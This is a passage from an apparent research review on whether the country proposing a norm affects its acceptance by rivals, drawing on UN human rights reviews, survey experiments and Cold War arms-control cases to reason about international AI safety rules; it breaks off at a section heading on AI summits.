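UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) found that two and a half years after the first reviews, governments had fully or partly acted on 48% of all recommendations and 55% of those they had accepted. Terman and Voeten cite a figure of 19% from the same study for recommendations governments had not accepted. The gap between 55% and 19% doesn't prove that acceptance leads to action, because governments tend to accept recommendations they find easy to carry out.

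Such estimates also depend on whom researchers ask. Lane compares UPR Info's figure with a Universal Rights Group study of 74 countries, which found that governments had at least partly implemented 68% of first-cycle recommendations. UPR Info relied mainly on civil society organisations, while the Universal Rights Group used governments' own reports, written about four years after the reviews. Lane adds that a government may carry out a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the review, such as a court ruling or a policy it already favoured.

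Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, avoided part of this problem by studying reviews that the Human Rights Council had scheduled by drawing lots, so their timing was independent of how governments were behaving. Reviews led governments to grant more amnesties to political opponents and put more officials on trial for past abuses, but to set up fewer truth commissions, which are official inquiries into past abuses. Schmidt attributes this to governments under scrutiny taking visible steps to comply while avoiding measures that might expose further violations. Overall respect for human rights did not change.

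The evidence on specific abuses is even weaker. In *Conflict-related sexual violence and the Universal Periodic Review*, Dietrich, Hug and Pauselli (2025) looked at whether government forces committed less sexual violence after other states had raised the subject. The results varied with the data source and the number of years since the review, and most of their measures showed no clear reduction. They had no good comparison group, because every government known to have committed such violence had received recommendations about it.

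These results concern reviews and recommendations in general, so they do not show whether governments are more likely to carry out a recommendation accepted from a friend than one accepted from a rival. The six-point effect is therefore evidence only about what governments officially say.

### How far the findings apply to AI safety

Closeness in UN voting is an imperfect measure of rivalry. India and China often vote together as developing countries, so the measure may count them as fairly close even though India treats China as a rival. Countries can also vote differently without being hostile to each other.

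Research on North Korea covers relationships closer to open enmity. *Who gets picked on and why?* (Jang and Woo, 2025) studies North Korea as a reviewer. The country has made about 120 recommendations to others since 2008. It criticised countries more when they voted differently from it or had imposed sanctions on it, and praised those that voted like it. In 2021, for example, it told Australia to end "deep-rooted racism". The paper also cites Hwang (2021), which found that North Korea's acceptance of recommendations it received varied with its diplomatic ties to the reviewer, including how that country had voted on sanctions in the Security Council. However, few governments are as isolated as North Korea's, so the size of the effect there is weak evidence of how Washington and Beijing would treat each other's proposals.

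A human rights recommendation also takes up only part of the reviewer's three-minute speech, whereas an AI safety norm would normally bind the government proposing it as well. Mutual obligations raise the worry that a rival will not comply, which hardly arises with human rights. A government loses no military advantage by releasing political prisoners while its rival keeps its own locked up, but it could lose a great deal by delaying a powerful AI model if its rival secretly goes ahead.

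Officials also know less about AI testing than about the treaties and laws that many human rights recommendations concern. It is easier to suspect the proposer when the content is unfamiliar, so the source effect could well be larger for AI than six or eight points, at least while the norms are new.

The findings about content probably transfer better to AI. "AI should remain under human control" resembles the general recommendations that governments readily accept, while a request to let outsiders test unreleased models resembles the specific ones they accept about half the time. A sponsor might therefore lose more support by making a vague norm specific than by being somewhat unpopular. The subject should matter too, so a Western government that wanted China to adopt a testing rule would do better to start with biological weapons than with political censorship. Terman and Byun's argument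 suggests that it would choose censorship if it mainly wanted to embarrass Beijing.

The proposing country's own conduct should also matter. Terman and Voeten found that governments were more willing to accept recommendations from countries with better human rights records, even after controlling for how close the two countries were. The AI equivalent would be a country that already tests its own models and publishes the results.

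## Survey experiments on foreign messages and cooperation

Survey experiments assign texts to respondents at random, so they avoid the main weakness of the human rights data, which is that rivals may have made harder requests than friends did. But most experiments vary what a foreign country does or says rather than who proposes a rule, and most deal with trade or human rights.

### Changing only the partner's name

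*How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes* (Schweinberger, 2022) came close to holding a proposal constant while changing its source. In November 2020, 4,181 people in the United States and China read that their country was considering a trade agreement. For Americans, the other party was an ally, an adversary, China or an unnamed country. Chinese respondents read about the United States instead of China. Schweinberger also randomized whether the partner had kept its past trade promises, had broken them, or had no stated record.

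Respondents rated their support from −3 to +3. When told nothing about the partner's record of keeping promises, Americans gave an average of about 1.6 to an agreement with an ally and 1.1 to the same agreement with China. Naming China instead of an ally therefore lowered support by about half a point, but Americans still favoured the agreement on average. A record of broken promises lowered support more, to about 0.4 for the ally and −0.1 for China.

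Schweinberger concludes that the partner's identity matters least when it has broken its promises, because the gap between ally and rival was no longer statistically significant. But on these rounded figures, the gap among American respondents is still half a point, so it may not have shrunk at all. Among Chinese respondents, identity mattered most when the partner had kept its promises. A reliable ally averaged about 1.7 and a reliable United States 1.1, so a good record did not make people overlook the rivalry.

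In a second test, respondents chose between pairs of trade agreements. The partner's record in military affairs and human rights mattered to Americans almost as much as its record in trade. A government that breaks its word on other issues may therefore find it harder to win support for an AI agreement. But people may prefer to trade with allies because it is safer to depend on them, and that reason applies less to a shared testing rule.

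Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that on AI, people in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least. This is a reason to expect that a message's source affects how persuasive it is, but the surveys didn't test that. In an experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants read that a new AI model came from either the United States or China, then discussed a controversial topic with it for three rounds. The model changed their opinions to a similar degree whichever country they were told it came from. People may distrust a foreign source in general and still be persuaded by its arguments.

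People in countries outside the rivalry may object to leadership by any great power. Arias and Hulvey (2024) ran an experiment in Brazil and France in which Chinese leadership of the UN improved China's reputation but made the UN seem less legitimate. American leadership of international organisations also reduced their legitimacy. Being good at AI may not help a country much either. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries believed China was ahead of the United States in AI, but trust in China was not correspondingly high. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms spread from successful countries, but those countries may also need to be trusted.

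### When the other country raises barriers

A country's own conduct can also reduce foreign support for cooperating with it. For *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2022) ran three surveys of about 3,000 people each in China. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the United States had raised its trade barriers. Everyone then said what China should do with its own barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot).

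| Survey | Change in support for open trade | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | about −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July–August 2019 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April–May 2021 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

The effect was similar under Trump and Biden, and during calm and tense periods of the trade war. In the second survey, some respondents read that the tariffs fell mainly on China and others that they hit all of America's main partners. The China version lowered support for open trade slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Respondents who also read that retaliation would violate World Trade Organization rules were 0.4 points more supportive of open trade than those who read only about the tariffs.

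The first two surveys included parallel experiments on high-technology policy, which is closer to AI. Respondents who read about American restrictions on high-tech products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. Steinberg and Tan also repeated the trade experiment with 1,216 people in Argentina in December 2019, days after Trump had announced tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium. The reminder reduced the share who supported freer trade by 7.6 percentage points. Argentina is not a strategic rival of the United States, so people can react this way without rivalry.

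In the third survey, people answered a separate question about trade with the United States. Their answers accounted for only about 9% of the fall in support for trade overall. Steinberg and Tan infer that most of the fall reflected "generalized reciprocity", in which people who feel mistreated by one country become less cooperative with all. The 9% may be too low. Respondents answered the general question first, which can affect such estimates, and even those who read no reminder rated trade with the United States at only 2.6 out of 10, so there was little room for a fall.

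If the same pattern holds for AI, American restrictions on chip sales could make the Chinese public less willing to accept any international AI rule, including one from Singapore. An observer might then mistake a response to American conduct for a response to the sponsor's identity. The samples were younger and better educated than the Chinese population. Because the experiments reminded people of facts that many already knew, they measure the effect of bringing American barriers to mind, which may differ from the effect of the barriers themselves.

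### When the rival breaks the norm

A sponsor's hypocrisy might discredit the norm it promotes as well as the sponsor itself. Gruffydd-Jones (2025), in *Call Me By Your Name*, tested this in China using news of American discrimination against minorities. Respondents read either a paragraph about unfair policing, lower wages and surveillance of Muslims in the United States, or a neutral paragraph about minorities around the world. They then rated how serious discrimination was in China and whether they agreed with three policies, such as making religious and ethnic discrimination illegal.

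The news served the Chinese government's purposes. In the 2019 survey, it raised the share of respondents with a negative view of the United States from 59% to 69%, and the share reporting the highest level of patriotism from 66% to 75%. But it also made respondents more supportive of minority rights and more critical of discrimination at home. In *The transnational impacts of American discrimination against minorities*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) used the same text in two democracies and got different results.

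| Country and date | Respondents | Perceived discrimination at home (100-point scale) | Support for minority rights (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, summer 2018 | 409 | +5 | +0.14 |
| China, 2019 | 974 | +7 | +0.1 |
| India, July 2019 | 1,313 | −5 | −0.12 |
| UK, March 2020 | 426 | +6 | not asked |
| UK, September 2020 | 455 | no effect | not asked |

In India, the share who thought discrimination should be illegal fell from 79% to 72%. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that the difference depends on how much people already hear about the subject. Chinese censors suppress most discussion of minority rights at home, so news about America introduces people to an unfamiliar issue. Indians were already arguing about it during an election year. The British surveys fit this explanation, because the effect disappeared after the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis had made race a prominent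 issue in Britain too. But the second British survey also added a passage about discrimination in the UK, so it is unclear which change mattered. The explanation also does not account for why support fell in India instead of staying the same. Indians who strongly liked the United States may have taken American behaviour as a guide to what is acceptable, since perceived discrimination fell most among them.

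It is unclear whether rivalry caused the Chinese result. Some respondents in the 2019 survey read about discrimination in Iran, which is not China's rival, and their answers moved in the same direction. The effect was weaker than that of the American version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some respondents may also have given answers they thought looked respectable.

The effect of criticism seems to depend on its target. Gruffydd-Jones contrasts these results with earlier work, including a 2022 study of China by the same author, which found that foreign criticism, especially from rivals, can sometimes increase citizens' support for their own government's abuses. People may defend their own country when they hear it condemned, but hearing a rival condemned may lead them to start applying the same standard at home. In 2016, Gruffydd-Jones's team interviewed 70 people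 in a Chinese city and told them about discrimination against women in the United States. Without prompting, 26 of them went on to discuss women's rights in China.

For AI, this suggests that Chinese coverage of an American company's safety failure could do more to promote testing norms in China than an American lecture would. Chinese state media have a motive for such coverage. People's Daily ran almost twice as many stories on American racism in the four weeks after the United States criticised China's human rights record. Nobody has yet tested whether news of AI accidents works the same way.

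### Which Chinese messages reassure Americans

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) tested different messages from the same messenger. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Everyone read that China's foreign minister had said concerns about the programme in Africa were overstated. One group read nothing more, while the others also read one of three reasons: that China was forgiving and restructuring African debts, that the United States could share in the benefits, or that America invested in Africa too and its criticism was hypocritical. All respondents then rated the programme as a threat to American interests from 0 to 6.

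Debt relief, which costs China money, lowered the threat rating by 0.5 points among think tank researchers. The offer of shared benefits lowered it by about the same amount among Republican experts, security specialists and East Asia specialists. The complaint about hypocrisy backfired, raising the rating by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public. None of the messages reassured policymakers, who also rated the programme 0.8 to 1.1 points more threatening than the other groups did.

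These results give mixed support to the idea that a rival can earn trust by making binding commitments that require sacrifice, since this approach worked on people who write about policy but not on former policymakers. However, only 255 policymakers took part, or about 64 for each message if the groups were equal, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. They had worked on national security, trade or development under Bush, Obama or Trump in his first term, and their views may not match those of the current administration. A sentence about debt relief is also much weaker evidence of good intentions than actually opening a Chinese laboratory to inspectors would be.

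American messages about AI have had little more success. In 2019, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reported an experiment with messages about an AI arms race. Most barely changed Americans' preferences, though one reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27%.

### National or international AI rules

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between imaginary AI regulations. Each person compared nine pairs. The regulations varied randomly in purpose (safety or innovation), author (governments or technology companies) and level (national or international).

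Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. This effect was about four times that of either of the other two features. The preference for safety held in every country, although in China it fell just short of statistical significance.

Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg relate the Chinese and American results to those countries' dominance in AI, since people in a leading country have more to lose from shared rules. But Chinese respondents may also distrust rules that foreigners help to write, or have more confidence in their own government. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not vary which country proposed a regulation.

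Other surveys suggest that Americans' support for international cooperation on AI depends on how much control the United States would have to give up. Respondents in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* rated American dominance in AI as very important and Chinese dominance very unfavourably, yet preferred that multinational and public-private partnerships manage advanced systems. But Fathom's *AI Governance* found that support for international coordination on human-level AI dropped sharply when respondents were told that the United States would cede control. Views also differ by party. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the country to lead in AI.

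*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether it matters who proposes a rule. The researchers surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the UK, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Respondents compared proposals for international AI governance, each randomly attributed to the UN, the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together. The proposals also varied in the number of participating countries, the means of enforcement and the subject, such as autonomous weapons or user data. Because the attribution was independent of these other features, the design measures the effect of the source, averaged over many different proposals.

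People across the six countries preferred the UN as leader and strongly preferred proposals with many participants. This matches the unease about great powers in Brazil and France. A preference for the UN could come from distrust of a particular rival or from dislike of leadership by any single country. The survey also took place before the United States turned against many of the norms it had sponsored.

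### Why public opinion is weak evidence about governments

Few people choose a government for its position on AI treaties. Gallego and colleagues expect public opinion to play a minor role compared with other factors, though it may sometimes limit what governments can do. In a survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 74% of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with no significant difference between the parties, but such a majority is not enough to produce a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the American approach to AI, which emphasises innovation and national flexibility, was the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

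Officials may also hold different views from the public. The policymakers in Lin and Ralston's study, for example, gave high threat ratings. Officials have access to secret intelligence and must consider how a rival will respond.

Steinberg and Tan argue that public opinion matters even in China. In 2018 the government invited public comments on how to respond to American tariffs, and later cited public support to justify its retaliation. But a government that controls the news can help create the opinion it cites. Public hostility to a rival's AI proposal may therefore result from official policy rather than cause it.

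### An experiment on a single safety rule

No published experiment appears to have taken one AI safety rule, such as pre-release testing, and changed only the name of the country proposing it. In such an experiment, every respondent would read the same rule, for example one on testing for help with biological weapons, and the researchers would randomly vary three facts about it:

- The proposer is the United States, China, Singapore, a UN scientific panel or nobody in particular.
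- The proposer already applies the rule to its own developers, or does not.
- The respondent's government helped to draft the rule, or did not.

Surveys in the United States, China, India and Brazil would cover both the rivals and countries outside the rivalry. Respondents would rate the rule and say what they thought it required and whom it would burden. Those answers matter because the country named as the rule's source can change how people interpret it. For example, an American who sees China's name may assume that inspections would be weak.

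To separate such assumptions from reactive devaluation, researchers would also tell some respondents that independent experts had confirmed that the rule bound every country equally and that outsiders could verify compliance. If this closed the gap between the Chinese and American versions, people had probably been inferring things about the content. If the gap remained among people who understood and believed the assurance, they were probably reacting to the name itself.

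The necessary sample depends on the size of the effect. A standard approximation for the number of people in each of two groups is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who support the rule and d is the difference to be detected. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With support near 50%, detecting a six-point difference, similar to the one in the human rights reviews, requires about 1,090 people per group. Testing whether the experts' assurance closes a six-point gap requires about 2,180 people in each of four groups, or about 8,700 in all.

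Companies that run online surveys can supply that many members of the public, but not that many officials. With 255 policymakers in two equal groups, as many as Lin and Ralston had, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points. To detect smaller differences, they could ask each official to rate several rules, for example on testing, incident reporting and human control of nuclear launches, and randomly vary who is said to have proposed each one. Comparing each official's answers with one another would remove much of the variation between people. Recruiting the officials would still be difficult, above all in China, where Gruffydd-Jones had to leave out direct questions about support for the Communist Party even in a survey of ordinary citizens.

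## Earlier norms between rivals: nuclear, space and cyber

Survey researchers struggle to recruit officials, but governments keep records of what their officials say in private. Declassified American files from the 1960s and 1970s show how Soviet leaders first rejected and eventually accepted an American proposal to limit missile defences. India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Western resistance to a Chinese-Russian treaty on space weapons, and the UN's rules for conduct in cyberspace offer comparisons.

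### How the Soviet Union came to accept limits on missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s a group of American scientists concluded that such systems would make both superpowers less safe. If one country built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. Defences would also make a crisis more dangerous, because they would work better against the weakened retaliation of a country that had already been attacked than against a full first strike. Each side would therefore have a reason to fire first.

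The scientists took this argument to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear risk that began in 1957. According to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who knew him credited the informal meetings he had attended in between. The Soviet military was less receptive. In November 1964 it paraded a new interceptor, Galosh, which it then deployed around Moscow.

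The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument in February 1967, when British ministers in London urged him to consider a mutual halt. The US State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) records that he called the American reasoning "obscurantism and misanthropy" and objected to a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He also thought the British were simply supporting the Americans. Having a third country make the case did not help, at least when that country was the rival's close ally.

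But Kosygin also had a substantive objection. He said he fully understood that defences encourage the other side to build more offensive weapons, but argued that if both countries gave up only defences, they would spend the savings on offensive missiles. He repeated this to President Lyndon Johnson and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the talks probably written in 1968, the Americans answered that they wanted to limit both kinds of weapon. Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper, and that talks could achieve little during the Vietnam War.

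The Americans suspected that Moscow saw the proposal as an attempt by the dominant power to set the rules. In a letter of August 1967 (National Security Archive, 1967), an American in Moscow reported telling Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, that the United States was not trying to "freeze an advantage". Dobrynin answered that a diplomat could hardly win this argument at home, because opponents of an agreement raised technical points that he could not dispute. The American took these opponents to be the Soviet military.

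Scientists could dispute technical points. In December 1967 seven Americans, including Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Soviet scientists in Moscow. They had close contacts with both governments. Doty (1967), who led the American group, had told Defense Secretary McNamara that Soviet Premier Kosygin had reportedly approved the idea. The group also consulted American officials before leaving, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Almost all its members thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet Union into official talks.

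At the Moscow meeting, the Americans asked the Soviets to move towards the American position, but they had also moved towards Kosygin's. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), a Soviet participant named Khvostov was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offence and defence together, which he considered a change since 1964. Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser, replied that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defence.

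The United States was not setting an example at the time. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, recounts that McNamara had announced a limited American ABM system in September 1967, after explaining at length why missile defence was destabilising. When official arms talks began in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made a version of the argument that Kosygin had scorned, warning that even a thin defence might grow into one that made a first strike easier.

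In April 1970 the United States offered the Soviet Union a deal that would limit each country's missile defenses to its capital. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), President Richard Nixon and Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, may well have expected a refusal, which would have helped them persuade Congress to pay for more American sites. Soviet negotiators showed interest instead, and American officials worried that Congress would find out. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites, and the two governments cut the limit to one in 1974.

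### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that ideas from American experts spread to the Soviet Union and became the basis of the treaty. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Russian archives and interviews, concludes that peace activists and scientists sometimes played a crucial role by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel names two Soviet scientists who helped persuade their government, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov. Both were at the Moscow meeting.

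However, Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the treaty. Adler lists several, including America's technological lead, their wish to make nuclear parity permanent and their hope of moving money to the civilian economy. CIA analysts reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back their plans for Moscow's defences, probably because they recognised that a determined attack could defeat the system. If Soviet leaders believed this, they gave up little by signing.

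Rani finds strong evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds but very little about what they told their leaders. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely: that the scientists' argument was crucial, and that the leaders wanted an agreement and thought missile defences useless anyway. The case shows that experts can bring a rival's idea into their own country. It is weaker evidence that the leaders would have accepted the idea if they had valued missile defences.

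The two sides also did not need to sign for the same reason. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. Shared vocabulary could also hide a one-sided result. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the 1991 START I treaty embodied Washington's idea of strategic stability, not Moscow's.

The two countries later swapped positions on missile defence. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) describes how the United States adopted a looser reading of the ABM Treaty in the 1980s to make room for space-based defences, and how the Soviet Union objected. By 2000 Russia officially called the treaty "the cornerstone of strategic stability", according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000), although its attitude had varied more than its officials admitted.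 The United States withdrew in June 2002. A state can thus come to defend a norm that its rival proposed and then abandoned, much as China has defended international AI rules since 2025.

### India's refusal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while every other member must give up nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check its nuclear material. China, India's rival, had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and first tested a bomb in October 1964, so the treaty let China keep its weapons but would have barred India from having any.

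India had supported the general aim. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and in 1965 India helped persuade the UN General Assembly that any treaty should balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear countries. India judged that the final text did not do this, so it abstained when the Assembly endorsed the treaty and has never signed it. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, titled his essay on the subject "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

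Hostility to the proposer explains little of India's refusal. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts together, and India did not change its answer after it signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. India also had a seat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the text. Wiener would expect such access to reduce objections, but it did little good when the sponsors would not give up the clause that India found unfair. India objected to discrimination on principle, but the objection also suited its wish to keep the option of a bomb.

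The Soviet Union had earlier refused an American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, on similar grounds. The plan would have given an international authority control over dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will not consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

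India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, so it did not adopt the treaty's central norm, but it did adopt many related norms. It controlled exports of sensitive nuclear technology, and in 2005 it passed a law against helping others to acquire weapons of mass destruction and ratified the international Convention on Nuclear Safety. That year it also agreed with the United States to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and follow the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That group, which other countries had founded in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from its restrictions on nuclear trade in 2008.

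A count of signatures alone would therefore miss much of India's uptake. The promise of trade probably explains part of it, but India also had its own reasons to keep nuclear technology from its neighbours.

India has also accepted a nuclear rule with its closest enemy, Pakistan. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, despite a war in 1999 and several later crises. The rule is narrow, binds both equally and doesn't require either to give up weapons.

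### The Chinese-Russian draft treaty on space weapons

In February 2008 China and Russia presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. The treaty would have banned weapons in orbit and any threat or use of force against objects in space. They offered a revised version in 2014. The United States rejected both, and because the conference works by consensus, negotiations never began.

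American officials complained that the draft had no means of verification and did not ban countries from possessing ground-launched missiles that could hit satellites. China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with such a missile in January 2007. The draft would have ruled out the space-based missile defences that some Americans wanted, but let China keep the weapon it had just tested.

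These were serious objections to the content, and the United States might well have refused the same text from an ally. The 2006 US space policy had already opposed new legal limits on American activities in space. Suspicion of the sponsors may have made the lack of a verification clause look worse, but the record does not show how much.

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), an opinion article critical of Beijing, notes that even countries that wanted binding rules for space did not support China and Russia's draft, and suggests that China's AI diplomacy could meet the same response. But support depended on what China and Russia asked for. In December 2014 the General Assembly voted 126 to 4 for a Russian-led resolution that encouraged countries to pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, a pledge most governments could make without giving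 anything up.

Western space proposals also met opposition. The European Union drafted a voluntary code of conduct for space activities, but in 2015 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa objected that the talks had no UN mandate. Their objection was about procedure, and three of the five countries were not strategic rivals of Europe.

In April 2022 the United States unilaterally promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched directly at satellites. That December 155 countries voted for a resolution calling on others to do the same. China and Russia voted against it, arguing that a ban on tests alone left the weapons in place, and India abstained. The promise attracted more support from third countries than from rivals. The United States also gave up little by making it, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite.

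### Cyber norms at the UN

Russia first raised information security at the UN General Assembly in 1998. Small groups of government experts did much of the later work, and in 2015 a group from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. One was that a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

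The next expert group failed to agree in 2017, mainly over how the laws of war and the right of self-defence apply to cyber attacks. In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member, while the United States proposed another small expert group. The Assembly approved the Russian plan with 119 votes and the American one with 138. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 countries voted for both. Many governments evidently did not want to choose between the two sponsors.

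Both groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms in 2021. The United States and Russia then co-sponsored a resolution that left a single open group. In July 2025 the group's members agreed to replace it with a permanent forum, even though Russia was at war in Ukraine. Russia had gained the open format it wanted, while the United States had kept its preferred norms. The norms were also voluntary, and by 2021 every government knew the text well.

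Chen and Gao (2024), in *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, treat a norm as a combination of a problem, a value and a behaviour, which helps to explain how the rivals could agree. Western governments mainly wanted to protect computer networks, while Russia and China also worried about information that might threaten their political control. Both sides could endorse the same behaviour, such as leaving power grids alone, without agreeing on the larger problem. Chen and Gao also find that China strongly prefers to promote its cyber norms through existing international forums and has only modest ambitions to overturn the system. Part of China's objection to Western cyber governance is therefore about which forums are used.

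### Four cases compared

| | Missile defence | Non-Proliferation Treaty (India) | Space weapons draft | Cyber norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Satellites could see launch sites and large radars | Inspectors checked civilian nuclear material | None in the draft | Very difficult, and none required |
| Obligations | Equal | Unequal by design | Equal on paper, but with uneven effects | Equal |
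| Rival's or objector's own experts | Soviet scientists, from the early 1960s | Indian diplomats negotiated but could not change the main terms | Little American part in the drafting | Government experts from all sides |
| Did the proposer bind itself first? | No, it planned its own system | No, the sponsors kept their weapons | Partly: Russia made a pledge in 2004 | No |
| Result | Treaty in 1972, American withdrawal in 2002 | No signature, but similar export and safety rules | No negotiations | Consensus, split and reunion, with poor compliance |

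Equal obligations seem to matter most for getting a rival's signature. Both norms that rivals accepted applied equally to each side, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty set openly unequal obligations and the space draft would have restricted the United States more than the states that proposed it. In both successful cases, the rival's own experts also worked on the problem for several years. Verification seems to matter more for compliance than for getting signatures. States agreed to cyber norms that nobody could enforce, and some kept hacking.

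The missile defence case counts against the idea that a proposer must restrain itself first. Nixon and Kissinger treated the planned American system as a bargaining chip, and fear of a race to build such systems gave Moscow a reason to accept limits. The threat of an American system may have persuaded Soviet leaders more than American restraint would have, but it also risked the arms race that the scientists wanted to prevent.

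Four cases are too few to show which factor was decisive. Even if each factor were a simple yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations. The factors also influence one another, since a government is more likely to send its experts to discuss a rule it already finds acceptable.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

People study the ABM Treaty partly because it succeeded, and a historian of arms control warned Rani against choosing a case for its outcome. Rani replied that the study aimed to show how much unofficial talks can achieve at their best, not what they usually achieve. That is a fair defence, but it means Pugwash doesn't show that a typical dialogue between American and Chinese AI scientists will change policy. Proposals that rivals dismissed in private also left little evidence, so the historical record probably makes agreement look easier than it was.

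It is also harder for a rival to check compliance with AI norms than with missile limits. An ABM system needs large radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. An AI model is software, which a company can copy, change or hide, and outsiders cannot tell from satellite images whether anyone has tested it. In this respect, AI safety testing and the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions resemble the cyber norms more than the ABM Treaty.

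Some researchers think that governments could verify AI agreements by monitoring the advanced chips used to train models. In a study covered by Hatz's review, Baker argues that this could make verification no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. But Sastry and colleagues, also covered in the review, note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that a developer can release a trained model to everyone. Chip monitoring would also reveal little about safety tests. It could show that a company had trained a large model, but not whether the company had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

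Private companies develop most frontier AI, and the same models serve commerce, science and war. Governments ran the nuclear programmes, and missile defences had no consumer market. A country that limits AI could therefore give up far more than the Soviet Union did under the ABM Treaty. A limit might also arrive too late. The treaty came eight years after the Pugwash meeting of January 1964, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months.

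Shared fear may be another missing condition. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean. Hatz also cites several authors who contrast today's disagreement about AI risks with the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. A severe AI accident might narrow that disagreement, but governments could also blame each other.

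Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful, including as a guide to what will not work. For example, Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that complex safety technology was harder to share because each side risked exposing sensitive information. American and Chinese developers would face the same difficulty. They could fairly safely exchange a list of dangerous abilities to test for, but sharing a method that required access to a model's inner workings might reveal how to build a better model.

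## Who signed the summit and military AI declarations

Of the many statements on AI that governments have issued since 2023, seven help compare Chinese and American behaviour. Three came from international AI summits and four are about military AI. None is legally binding. The wording, the hosts and the American administration changed over the period, so we can rule out some explanations for why a country refused to sign.

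### The three AI summits

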